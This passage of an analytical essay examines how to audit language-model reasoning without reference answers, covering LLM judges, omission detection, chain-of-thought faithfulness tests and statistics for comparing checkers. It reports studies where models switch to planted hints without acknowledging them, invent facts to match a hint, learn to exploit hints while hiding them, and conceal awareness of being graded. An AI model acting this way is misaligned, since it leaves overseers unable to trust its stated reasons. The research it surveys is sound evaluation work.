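A later paper by the same group, cited in Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), found that judges agreed less with physicians on clinical reasoning and safety than on criteria about the text itself. The rheumatology study, by contrast, found good agreement on safety, so a hospital can't assume that a judge validated on one task will be reliable on another.

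### An auditor that never sees the answer

Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, tested whether a judge could improve a model's reasoning without access to the correct answer. Their auditor, usually GPT-4o, reads a trace and gives four marks between 0 and 1:

- **Logical validity:** whether the conclusion follows from the steps.
- **Evidence:** whether every claim rests on the evidence supplied.
- **Alternatives:** whether the trace considers competing explanations.
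- **Causal level:** whether the evidence is of the kind the question needs.

The fourth mark uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together, predicting what an action would change, and working out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose borrowers who receive reminder letters default less often. That doesn't establish that sending more letters would reduce defaults, because the bank may send them mostly to customers who were already less likely to default.

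RAudit combines the four marks into a score for each trace and averages the scores if several models work on the problem. It then subtracts the average from a target of 0.8 to get a shortfall, so an average of 0.6 gives a shortfall of 0.2. The shortfall increases if the models converge on an answer while the evidence they cite overlaps less, which Chang and Geng treat as a sign of sycophancy (agreeing in order to please). A controller uses the shortfall to set how forcefully RAudit challenges the models in the next round. The process can last five rounds, but in the experiments it settled within two on average.

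Chang and Geng also try to prove that the force of the challenges won't swing back and forth, but their proof has a gap. Let γ be the share of one round's force that carries over to the next. The proof works only if a weighted sum of the controller's settings is at most 1 − γ, but the stated condition only requires the sum to be below 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, these limits are 0.1 and about 1.11.

The first experiment used 500 school arithmetic problems per model. Chang and Geng added a wrong answer as a hint from a confident user. The auditor then criticised the resulting trace, and the model tried again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows results after a firmly worded audit.

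| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | After audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4 | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.2 | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

Llama regained everything it had lost, and the others regained between 57% and 76%. In one case, Llama had correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 to match the hint. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and Llama corrected its answer. An auditor can detect that kind of error without knowing the correct answer, because the trace contradicts the conclusion.

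The audit may not have caused the whole improvement. In the Llama example, the auditor also told the model not to give priority to outside hints, which might have helped without any audit. The comparison was with a single unaudited attempt, so some of the gain could have come from having a second try. GPT-4o solves about 97% of these problems by itself, so as an auditor it could often have worked out the answer it wasn't shown.

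A politely worded audit worked less well, lowering Claude's accuracy from 95.4% to 94.4%. Chang and Geng attribute this to tone, but in their example the audits also differed in content. Claude had correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor suggested that the hint of $11,403 might mean Claude had missed a setup fee, and Claude then invented one.

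The causal experiment was harder. Each short case contained a trap, such as a hidden common cause. In the most demanding version, the auditor named the type of trap and the model had to draw a causal diagram before answering again. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 50.4% for Llama and from 33.2% to 41.2% for Claude. It fell by 2.2 points for GPT-4o and rose by 0.9 points for the other two models. Every model still got about half or more of the cases wrong.

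Those gains may also be less certain than they look, because the sample may have been smaller than stated. Chang and Geng report 1,000 cases, but every accuracy and change in that comparison matches a whole number of cases out of 226. If there were only 226 cases, the margin of error on each gain would be about 9 points, enough to leave Claude's improvement in doubt.

The choice of judge could reverse the result. Chang and Geng had GPT-5.2, a stronger model, evaluate the same responses GPT-4o had already judged. Criticism gave Claude a net gain of 30 correct answers with GPT-4o as judge, but a net loss of 11 with GPT-5.2. The share of correct answers that Claude abandoned under criticism rose from 17.1% to 33.3% when GPT-5.2 was the judge. The classifications of GPT-3.5 and Gemini also became less favourable, while those of Llama and GPT-4o stayed the same. Chang and Geng conclude that weak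 judges hide failures. That is plausible, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right.

Forceful criticism had helped in arithmetic but did harm on the causal cases. It made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers 14.8 percentage points more often than polite criticism did, without correcting any more errors. With Claude, it led to more corrections, but also to about as many more abandoned correct answers. A system that automatically sends a judge's criticism back to the model can therefore turn right answers into wrong ones. Sending the criticism to a human reviewer instead avoids this risk.

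Fifty-one of the causal cases stayed wrong for every model under every version of the audit. The traces in these cases were coherent but reached the wrong conclusion, much as memo B does. All the audited models are from an older generation, so the percentages might be quite different for current models.

### What judges reward

A judge that can't compare an answer with the correct one may rely on how the answer looks. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this with two sets of analyses of 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. A single prompt produced one set, and a series of prompts produced the other by making the model state hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions.

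Model judges from three families scored the structured analyses 8% to 32% higher than the plain ones. When judges from two families chose the better analysis in each pair without any criteria, they picked the structured one 96.2% of the time. Of four experts who didn't know which analysis was which, two preferred the plain version because it was more concrete and factually disciplined, one preferred the structured version for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference. The two who preferred the plain version found that the "hidden assumptions" in the structured version were things everyone in the field already knew.

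Four people are too few to show what experts in general prefer, but this split would be very unlikely if experts' preference were as strong as the judges'. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar gap in fiction. A panel of model judges preferred a reasoning model's stories 98.3% of the time, while humans preferred them 58.0% of the time.

Pakull and colleagues found that judges also favour text written by models. They tested six open-weight judges on German hospital documents that clinical experts had already rated. The experts preferred human-written discharge summaries in 84.6% of comparisons, while gpt-oss-120b, one of the better-aligned judges, preferred them in 66.3%. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* suggests that GPT-4o's ratings may have differed from doctors' because it recognised its own writing.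 Self-recognition can't be the main explanation in Pakull and colleagues' study, because several judges favoured the model-written summaries more than the model that wrote them did. A shared preference for the style of machine-written text explains this better.

When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices. Replacing the experts with gpt-oss-120b changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons and the score in 57.2% of single ratings.

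The 57.2% figure is a harsh measure because it counts any difference from the experts' consensus, and individual experts also differ from that consensus. Most judges' average error was not significantly worse than the experts' own on nursing summaries, but every judge was significantly worse on summaries of medical reports. Gpt-oss-120b also overrated the accuracy of report summaries more often than it underrated it, by 64 percentage points, and overrating accuracy could matter to patients.

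When language-model judges checked letters to cancer patients for errors, the best judge caught 90% of the major and critical errors and the worst caught 13%, although the best also raised many false alarms. Pakull and colleagues recommend using judges to select documents for a clinician to review, but not to approve documents without that review. Even then, about one serious error in ten would go unnoticed with the best judge, unless the clinician also checked some of the documents it had passed.

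### A rubric for clinical reasoning

One possible remedy is to define good reasoning more precisely. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026) presents a seven-part rubric covering factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Each part has a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of every score, and a separate flag records errors that would endanger the patient in that particular case.

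The part on reasoning process covers whether each step is supported and whether the reasoning as a whole is coherent, complete and free of needless repetition. An inference counts as supported if it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, even if the evidence doesn't strictly entail it. An answer gets 2 out of 5 for completeness if it leaves out one critical element and the omission materially weakens or changes the conclusion. Memo A would be an example from lending.

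The rubric doesn't specify which elements are critical. Jiang and colleagues require clinicians to review criteria for each case, including the findings, alternatives and actions that matter. So an evaluator using the rubric needs expert preparation but not one fixed correct answer. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different graders would give the same marks, whether the marks measure clinical reasoning, or whether the rubric is useful in practice.

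More detailed instructions can also make a judge worse. When Pakull and colleagues added explicit rules for each criterion, the average scoring error rose for all six models. Adding worked examples reduced the error for three of them. *Designing a Coherence Score (CS) for Structural Evaluation of LLM Outputs* (Attaguile, 2026) proposes a more general eight-part score, covering qualities such as stable terminology and the identification of hidden assumptions, but does not test it.

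### Why judges overlook omissions

A completeness criterion works only if the judge notices what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLM judges do this, using 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had a note that had passed checks against the consultation transcript and a copy with one error. They removed a fact established by the transcript from 298 copies and added or altered something in the other 202.

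Fox and colleagues built eight judges by varying three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. They measured how often each judge rated the faulty note below the sound version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

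In practice, a judge sees one note without the other note in its pair. The table shows how three of the eight judges performed this way. It also shows results for two methods that list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 1 point |
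| Support and completeness, yes or no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 9 |
| Support and completeness, scored, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 2 |
| List facts, then check each in separate stages | 24.6% | 2.7% | 22 |
| List and check facts in one prompt, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 31 |

Asking the judge to check for completeness mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. Repeated runs and automatic rewriting of the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Fox and colleagues explain that an omission, unlike an added error, leaves the judge no sentence to examine. A list of facts turns the vague question "is anything missing?" into specific ones, such as whether the note records the patient's allergy.

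The quality of the list matters. A crude version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of sound notes, because no real note includes every detail. The method in the fourth row removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance before deciding whether to flag a note.

Part of the improvement probably comes from extra computation, since the eight judges had to answer without reasoning first. Under that restriction, the prompt in the last row flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of sound ones, a discrimination of 1 point, compared with 31 without the restriction. One of the ordinary completeness judges also did much better when Fox and colleagues switched to a Gemini model that always reasons before answering, catching about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. The near-chance results therefore apply to judges that answer immediately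 and may underestimate judges that reason first.

The benchmark may also favour methods that list facts, because Fox and colleagues built it by listing facts. Fox works at Composo, a company that runs LLM judges. A physician did review ten notes on which the staged method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which verdict. The physician sided with the staged method every time, but was also one of the paper's authors.

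Even the best method missed 63% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages also missed most omissions. They caught a quarter to a third, about the same as their rate for factual errors.

All the methods had trouble when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. Memo A is probably such a case, because a memo recommending a loan would almost certainly state the new payment of 400 a month somewhere, perhaps in the loan's terms. A judge looking for that fact would find it and pass the memo, even though the calculation that needs it leaves it out.

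## What can a well-structured answer still hide?

Support audits and LLM judges assess a model's written reasons, but neither tests whether those reasons produced the answer. Suppose the loan file contains a branch manager's email calling the applicant a valued customer. A model might approve the loan because of the email, then write a memo that cites only income and job security.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. (Confusingly, the same word can also mean support from a source document, as in the finance test by Caillaut and colleagues.)

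### Planting a hint

In the usual test, the experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the second reasoning trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They found that cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert changed models' answers, while the explanations contained other reasons. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, it was acknowledged in the trace 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

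Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports those earlier results and extends the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Five of the hints were text, and they changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Young used two methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. In the other, any trace with telltale words such as "professor" counted as acknowledging it, and three model judges assessed the rest.

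| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's count | Acknowledged, by the word-search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

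By Sonnet's count, the overall rate was 70%, and individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. The two hints with the lowest rates, an earlier draft and a senior colleague's opinion, are also the most like what a professional file contains.

The professor row shows how much the scores depend on the definition. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning, so they would pass a word search but not Sonnet's assessment. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, against 39% in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a more lenient judge. Therefore, no single percentage should count as a fixed property of a model.

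Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words referring to the hint. On average, such words appeared in about 88% of the traces but 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the traces and 0% of the answers. A bank that kept the memo but not the trace would lose most of this evidence.

### Hints in medicine and in retrieved files

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a hint test on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The hint stated that a particular wrong option was correct.

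| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

An instruction-following model may reasonably treat such a blunt statement as information from the user, so the high rate of compliance isn't very surprising. It is more worrying that most of the explanations don't mention the statement. A physician who read one of those without seeing the prompt would find a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign of where the answer came from.

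Hints can also appear in documents that an agent retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with questions that have no agreed answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They put evidence of the user's views either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer those views.

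In all 15 open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, the trace was less likely to include a stated intention to suit the user's views when evidence of those views came through a tool, or when the model had to infer them. Answers that matched the user's preference without any such statement were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the evidence came through a tool.

Some answers may not mention the planted preference because it did not influence them. Each question had two sides, and the experiment planted preferences for both, so an answer that ignored the evidence could still match it by coincidence. Answers matched the planted preference in only 43% to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the model already took a firm position without the evidence, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If models ignore retrieved emails more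 often than direct messages, more of the matches with emails will be coincidences.

In their second experiment, which doesn't depend on what a model discloses in its trace, they had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each answer had been adapted to a preference. It scored an adapted answer higher than an unadapted one 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Showing it the trace as well as the answer raised this rate by one or two percentage points when the evidence was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the evidence came through a tool.

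### Does silence make the reasoning false?

A trace can leave out an influence and still contain steps that the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model performs many computations in parallel, so any step-by-step account must omit some. In experiments added to the published version (2026), mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings with a larger computing budget. Hints that a trace never mentioned could still affect the answer by changing the reasoning in the trace.

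METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggest that traces may contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if not everything in them should be taken at face value. That may not hold for every new model. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well its traces can be monitored.

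A more direct test changes the material that a step relies on. Afolabi and colleagues required each step of an explanation to quote a passage from the question, then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as likely evidence that many of the stated reasons didn't drive the answer. This is weaker evidence than the hint test provides, because a diagnosis with five supporting findings should still hold without one of them.

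They also report that blacking out passages helped more often than it harmed. They are comparing the share of wrong answers it repaired with the share of right answers it damaged, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to repair. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) altered the premises of 50 formal logic problems and checked whether the steps that depended on them changed too. In 66% of the problems that the model had solved correctly, at least one step stayed the same when a premise it should have depended on changed. But every such case involved a premise that introduces an entity, which is a known blind spot of the test, so the 66% may be due more to the test's limits than to flaws in the model's reasoning.

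*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) proposes four other tests for models that replace some or all of the written steps with vectors inside the neural network. Replacing the text with the vector should leave the rest of the output unchanged (causality). The vector should also keep only what the output needs (minimality), differ when the answers differ (separability), and stay the same when only an answer's wording changes, while preserving any uncertainty about which answer is right (stability).

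Three methods that require no extra training failed all four tests on five open-weight models. Of three trained methods, tested on small versions of Llama and GPT-2 with school maths problems, two failed only minimality and the third passed only separability and stability. These results matter here mainly because a model that reasons in vectors leaves fewer written steps for a structural audit to check. They don't show whether a written credit memo reflects the model's reasoning.

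### Right diagnoses with flawed reasons

Physicians can find errors in a model's reasoning trace without determining what caused its answer. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model's diagnoses were 95% accurate, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. If both figures cover the same cases, at least about 63% of cases had a correct diagnosis but a flawed trace.

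Other reviewers found far fewer problems. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study of DeepSeek-R1, reports few reasoning mistakes, although the model's longer outputs were more often wrong. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) includes a blinded clinical audit of explanations that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote for 42 hospital admissions. About 92% of the explanations for a diagnosis were clinically valid, but when the model had to justify the specific billing-style diagnosis code that goes on the record, only 67% of the explanations supported that code.

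The share of traces found to be flawed also depends on who reviews them. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, physicians answered image-based questions and reviewed the model's explanations. Across nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A hospital that asks less experienced staff to review explanations may therefore undercount errors.

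A trace may also contain no false steps but rest on too little evidence. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) let 12 models that read text and images request information over eight turns. To succeed, a model had to reach a sufficiently correct diagnosis and obtain all the evidence that physicians had marked as essential. Eight models succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Mini in 3.1%. Some of those failures were wrong diagnoses, but *DDX-TRACE* also found that correct guesses rarely had complete evidence behind them.

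### Writing for the audit

Once a bank rejects memos that fail a structural check, the model's developer has a reason to make its memos pass. The model could pass more often by reasoning better or just by producing the required form. As the FIRAC and formatted-trace results showed, a model can fill in every required part and still get the content wrong.

Language models can easily produce a convincing argument for a conclusion chosen in advance. For *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers gave models the correct answer and asked for clear, convincing steps leading to it. A lender could accidentally get a memo written this way with a prompt such as "write the case for approving this loan".

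Gema and colleagues tested an instruction, of the kind a compliance department might write, to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how that source had shaped the answer. With this instruction, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 less often used preferences that came through a tool without acknowledging them. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, the difference in unacknowledged use between tools and user messages also shrank, but mostly because unacknowledged use rose for user messages, so a bank that tracked only the difference would have counted this as an improvement.

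There is less evidence on training. Young cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which rewarding models for results taught them to exploit planted hints, but their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The experiment shows that scores can improve without the reasoning becoming more candid, but because the training didn't reward good-looking traces, it doesn't show that models learn to fool an audit.

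Digital Applied (2026) gives a second-hand account of a finding from Anthropic's June 2026 report on its own models. In about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks with a high risk of cheating the grader, there were internal signs that the model had detected it was being graded, almost always without any mention in its text. This changed the presentation, for example by adding hedging, but not the code.

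In medicine, *Clinical-R1* (2025) trained a small model with rewards that penalised unsupported additions and required conclusions to refer back to earlier sentences. Its explanations then cited more case evidence and rejected more of the competing diagnoses. This may help a physician who wants to check the case, but the scores measure much the same behaviour that the training encouraged. In the *MERLIN-DDx* audit, explanation quality was the same with and without an automatic checking loop.

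Feedback from an audit can also improve answers, as GraphRail's diagnoses did for Search-R1. But no published experiment in finance, law or medicine appears to have trained a model to pass a structural audit and then had experts count the remaining errors without knowing which version they were reading. If the pass rate rose and the error count stayed the same, the model would have learned only to produce the structure the audit checks.

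### Justifying an answer and causing it

Defenders of structural audits have a good reply to these objections. An appeal court reviews the reasons in a judgment, not whether the judge had made up her mind before writing them. If the stated facts are true and the law applies to them as she wrote, the judgment stands. People also often find their reasons after reaching a conclusion, and institutions cope by requiring reasons that others can check and challenge.

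In the correct credit memo, the stated reason for declining the loan is that payments would exceed the 35% limit. Even if the model actually declined it because an email called the applicant unreliable, the refusal would still be right under the bank's policy, and the applicant could check every figure in the memo. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) likewise treats causation as a separate quality to measure, because an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning didn't produce it.

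I find the reply convincing when someone must decide whether to rely on one document, the evidence is complete, and the rule leaves little room for judgement. It is weaker when evidence may be missing. In court, the losing side has a strong incentive to point out a fact that the judge ignored. Usually no one argues against a credit memo, so a model that started from "approve" could leave out the new loan, as memo A does, without anyone objecting.

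The audit also needs to include the original task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes traces in which Claude was instructed to stay faithful to supplied sources but followed its own assessment of safety instead. The reasoning looked responsible, and only a reader who had the original instruction could see that the task had changed.

Where a policy allows discretion, the reply mostly fails. For example, two applicants might both have new jobs and be just under the 35% limit. The model approves one, citing her higher salary, and declines the other, citing his short time in the job. Each memo is defensible and would pass the audit. But if the model really approved the first applicant because of the manager's email in her file, the bank has treated equal applicants unequally, and neither memo shows it.

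The causes of a model's decisions also matter to anyone who wants to predict its next decision or correct its mistakes, including when the model is an automated judge. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), LLM judges and clinicians assessed whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. When both called an answer complete, their reasons had nothing in common 49.3% of the time. The agreement is enough for someone who needs only the verdict, but a program that rewrites answers using the judge's reasons may add something unimportant and leave a dangerous omission in place.

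The bank can test for the email's influence by running the model on the loan file with and without the email, several times each to allow for chance, and comparing the decisions. This requires no reference answer, but it requires access to the model and the file, so an outside auditor with only the finished memo couldn't do it.

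## How can a checker be tested when there are no labels?

A bank usually doesn't know which of its memos are faulty, so it can't measure a checker's detection and false-alarm rates directly. It can still test whether the checker responds to a known difference, compare what several checkers flag, or pay experts to label a small sample.

### Testing with a known difference

Norwegian public agencies face this problem when they choose a chatbot, because no suitable labelled safety test exists in Norwegian. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for such cases. One model plays a user and asks probing questions, the chatbot under test replies, and an LLM judge grades the severity of any failure. SimpleAudit then gives the chatbot a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

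Gautam and colleagues tested the tool on chatbots that they knew to differ in safety. They compared ordinary open-weight models with copies that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests, and ran each version through eight scenarios ten times. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of its altered copy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With mid-sized or large open-weight models as questioner and judge, AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00.

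A tool that only counted refusals might have done as well, and Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast doesn't cover every kind of unsafe behaviour. A bank would have the same difficulty if it planted errors in sound memos, as researchers have done with clinical traces, because success would show only that the checker responds to errors like the planted ones.

The score should also depend mainly on the chatbot, not on which models ask the questions and grade the replies. Gautam and colleagues measured this with partial eta squared, which divides the variance due to one factor by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. It was 0.52 for the chatbot, 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge. These figures add up to more than 1 because each has a different denominator. As shares of the total variance, they come to roughly 38% for the chatbot, 14% for the questioner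 and 12% for the judge, with 36% unexplained. A different questioner or judge would therefore still change the scores noticeably, though less than a different chatbot would.

The evidence on stability is weaker than it looks. For the ordinary chatbots, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points per scenario, while a nine-run average differed by only 0.9. But the ten-run average includes those nine runs, and that overlap alone shrinks the difference about ninefold for any score with independent runs. Given the 8.3-point difference for single runs, a fresh set of ten would typically give a scenario average about 4 points from the old one. The average over all eight scenarios would vary less.

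Small judges missed many serious failures. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a rating of low or no failure to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The rate was about 10% for the two largest open-weight judges and 4% for GPT-5 itself when it graded the same conversations again. GPT-5 is a stronger model, but it can also miss failures, and these figures exclude any that it missed.

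A stronger questioner, however, could make the tool less useful for comparing chatbots. When GPT-5 asked the questions, the ordinary chatbots all scored about equally badly.

Gautam and colleagues then applied the same tests to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic with 38 default scores. Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour passed. Its score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was stable and depended mainly on the chatbot, but it couldn't distinguish the ordinary from the altered versions of two of the three models (AUROC 0.39 and 0.54). This score mostly tracked model size, which shows that a checker can give repeatable scores while measuring the wrong quality.

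Even a tool that passes these tests can only compare chatbots, and only when the scenarios, grading rules, questioner, judge and number of runs are the same. Gautam and colleagues state that SimpleAudit can't establish that a chatbot is safe in general, that the scenarios cover every hazard, or that the chatbot complies with the law. In their Norwegian comparison, the largest Borealis model scored 43.7 out of 100, 6 points higher than a Gemma 3 model of the same size, and had fewer critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). The agency's own experts would still have to decide whether that score is good enough for a public service.

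### What agreement between checkers reveals

A bank with several checkers can run them all on the same unlabelled memos and compare their flags. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

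The method assumes that errors are independent given the truth. That is, among faulty memos, whether checker X raises a flag has no bearing on whether checker Y does, and the same holds among sound memos. Let p be the share of faulty memos, d a checker's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then

P(both flag) = p × d_X × d_Y + (1 − p) × f_X × f_Y

P(X flags) = p × d_X + (1 − p) × f_X

and likewise for Y. The covariance of their flags is P(both flag) minus P(X flags) × P(Y flags). Multiplying this out and simplifying gives

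cov(X, Y) = p(1 − p) × (d_X − f_X) × (d_Y − f_Y)

The last two factors are the checkers' discriminations. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proves an equivalent formula and uses it to rank checkers without labels.

Suppose that 20% of memos are faulty, so p(1 − p) is 0.16, and that checkers X, Y and Z have discriminations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The bank doesn't know the discriminations, but with enough memos it would observe these covariances:

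| Pair | Covariance |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0320 |
| X and Z | 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0240 |
| Y and Z | 0.16 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0192 |

Multiplying the two covariances that involve X and dividing by the third cancels Y and Z. The result is 0.0320 × 0.0240 / 0.0192 = 0.04, which equals 0.16 times the square of X's discrimination. Dividing by 0.16 gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.5, as it should be. (The bank must also assume that the checkers beat random flagging, because three checkers that were equally wrong would produce the same covariances.)

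This calculation needs p. If the bank wrongly believed that 10% of memos were faulty, it would calculate X's discrimination as 0.67. But it can rank the checkers without p, because X's discrimination is 0.0240/0.0192 = 1.25 times Y's. Dawid and Skene's method estimates p as well, from how often each combination of flags occurs.

The bank would also need many memos. The covariance of Y and Z is only 0.0192, and if each checker had a false-alarm rate of 10%, an estimate from 200 memos would have a standard error of about 0.012.

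### When checkers share a blind spot

Adding more memos can't fix errors that the checkers share. Suppose that 40% of the faulty memos have an omission like memo A's, and that all three checkers treat these memos as if they were sound. If their true discriminations are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, they must find more of the other faults, so they agree more often than they would without the shared errors.

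| Checker | True discrimination | Estimate if the bank knows p | Estimate if the method also estimates p |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Every checker looks better than it is. In the last column, the method also puts the share of faulty memos at 12% instead of 20%, because it counts memos with invisible omissions as sound. If "faulty" means "visibly faulty", the flags fit the assumption of independent errors perfectly, so no statistical test on them could reveal the problem, however many memos the bank had.

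If only some of the checkers share a blind spot, the bank may be able to tell. With a fourth checker W, independence implies that

cov(W, X) × cov(Y, Z) = cov(W, Y) × cov(X, Z)

because both sides contain the same four discriminations. A clear mismatch means that some of the checkers make related errors. Parisi and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a small "cartel" of checkers pursues a target other than the truth, and show that it leaves a distinct pattern in the covariances.

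LLM judges share errors to a remarkable degree. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, much as the support audit does. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth then gives

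k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the nine models had made errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly below the majority vote.

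Some of the shared errors probably reflect ambiguous sentences, since a third of the pairs were chosen from those that people disagreed on most. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Using models from different developers barely helped. The two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such dependence to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts.

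*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that, like semantic entropy, the entropy of a panel's votes is zero whenever the panel's members all agree, even if they are all wrong. A bank should therefore not treat a panel's unanimity as proof that its verdict is correct.

Very different kinds of check create the opposite problem. Suppose that half of the faulty memos are like memo A and half are like memo B. Suppose also that a procedure query catches all of the first kind, a claim checker catches all of the second, and neither raises a false alarm. Each check then has a discrimination of 0.5, so the formula predicts a covariance of 0.04. But the two checks never flag the same memo, so the actual covariance is −0.01. Under the formula, this would imply that one of them is worse than random flagging, even though together they catch every fault. Agreement is therefore a poor test for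 checks that the bank has chosen to complement one another.

### Correcting the flag rate with expert labels

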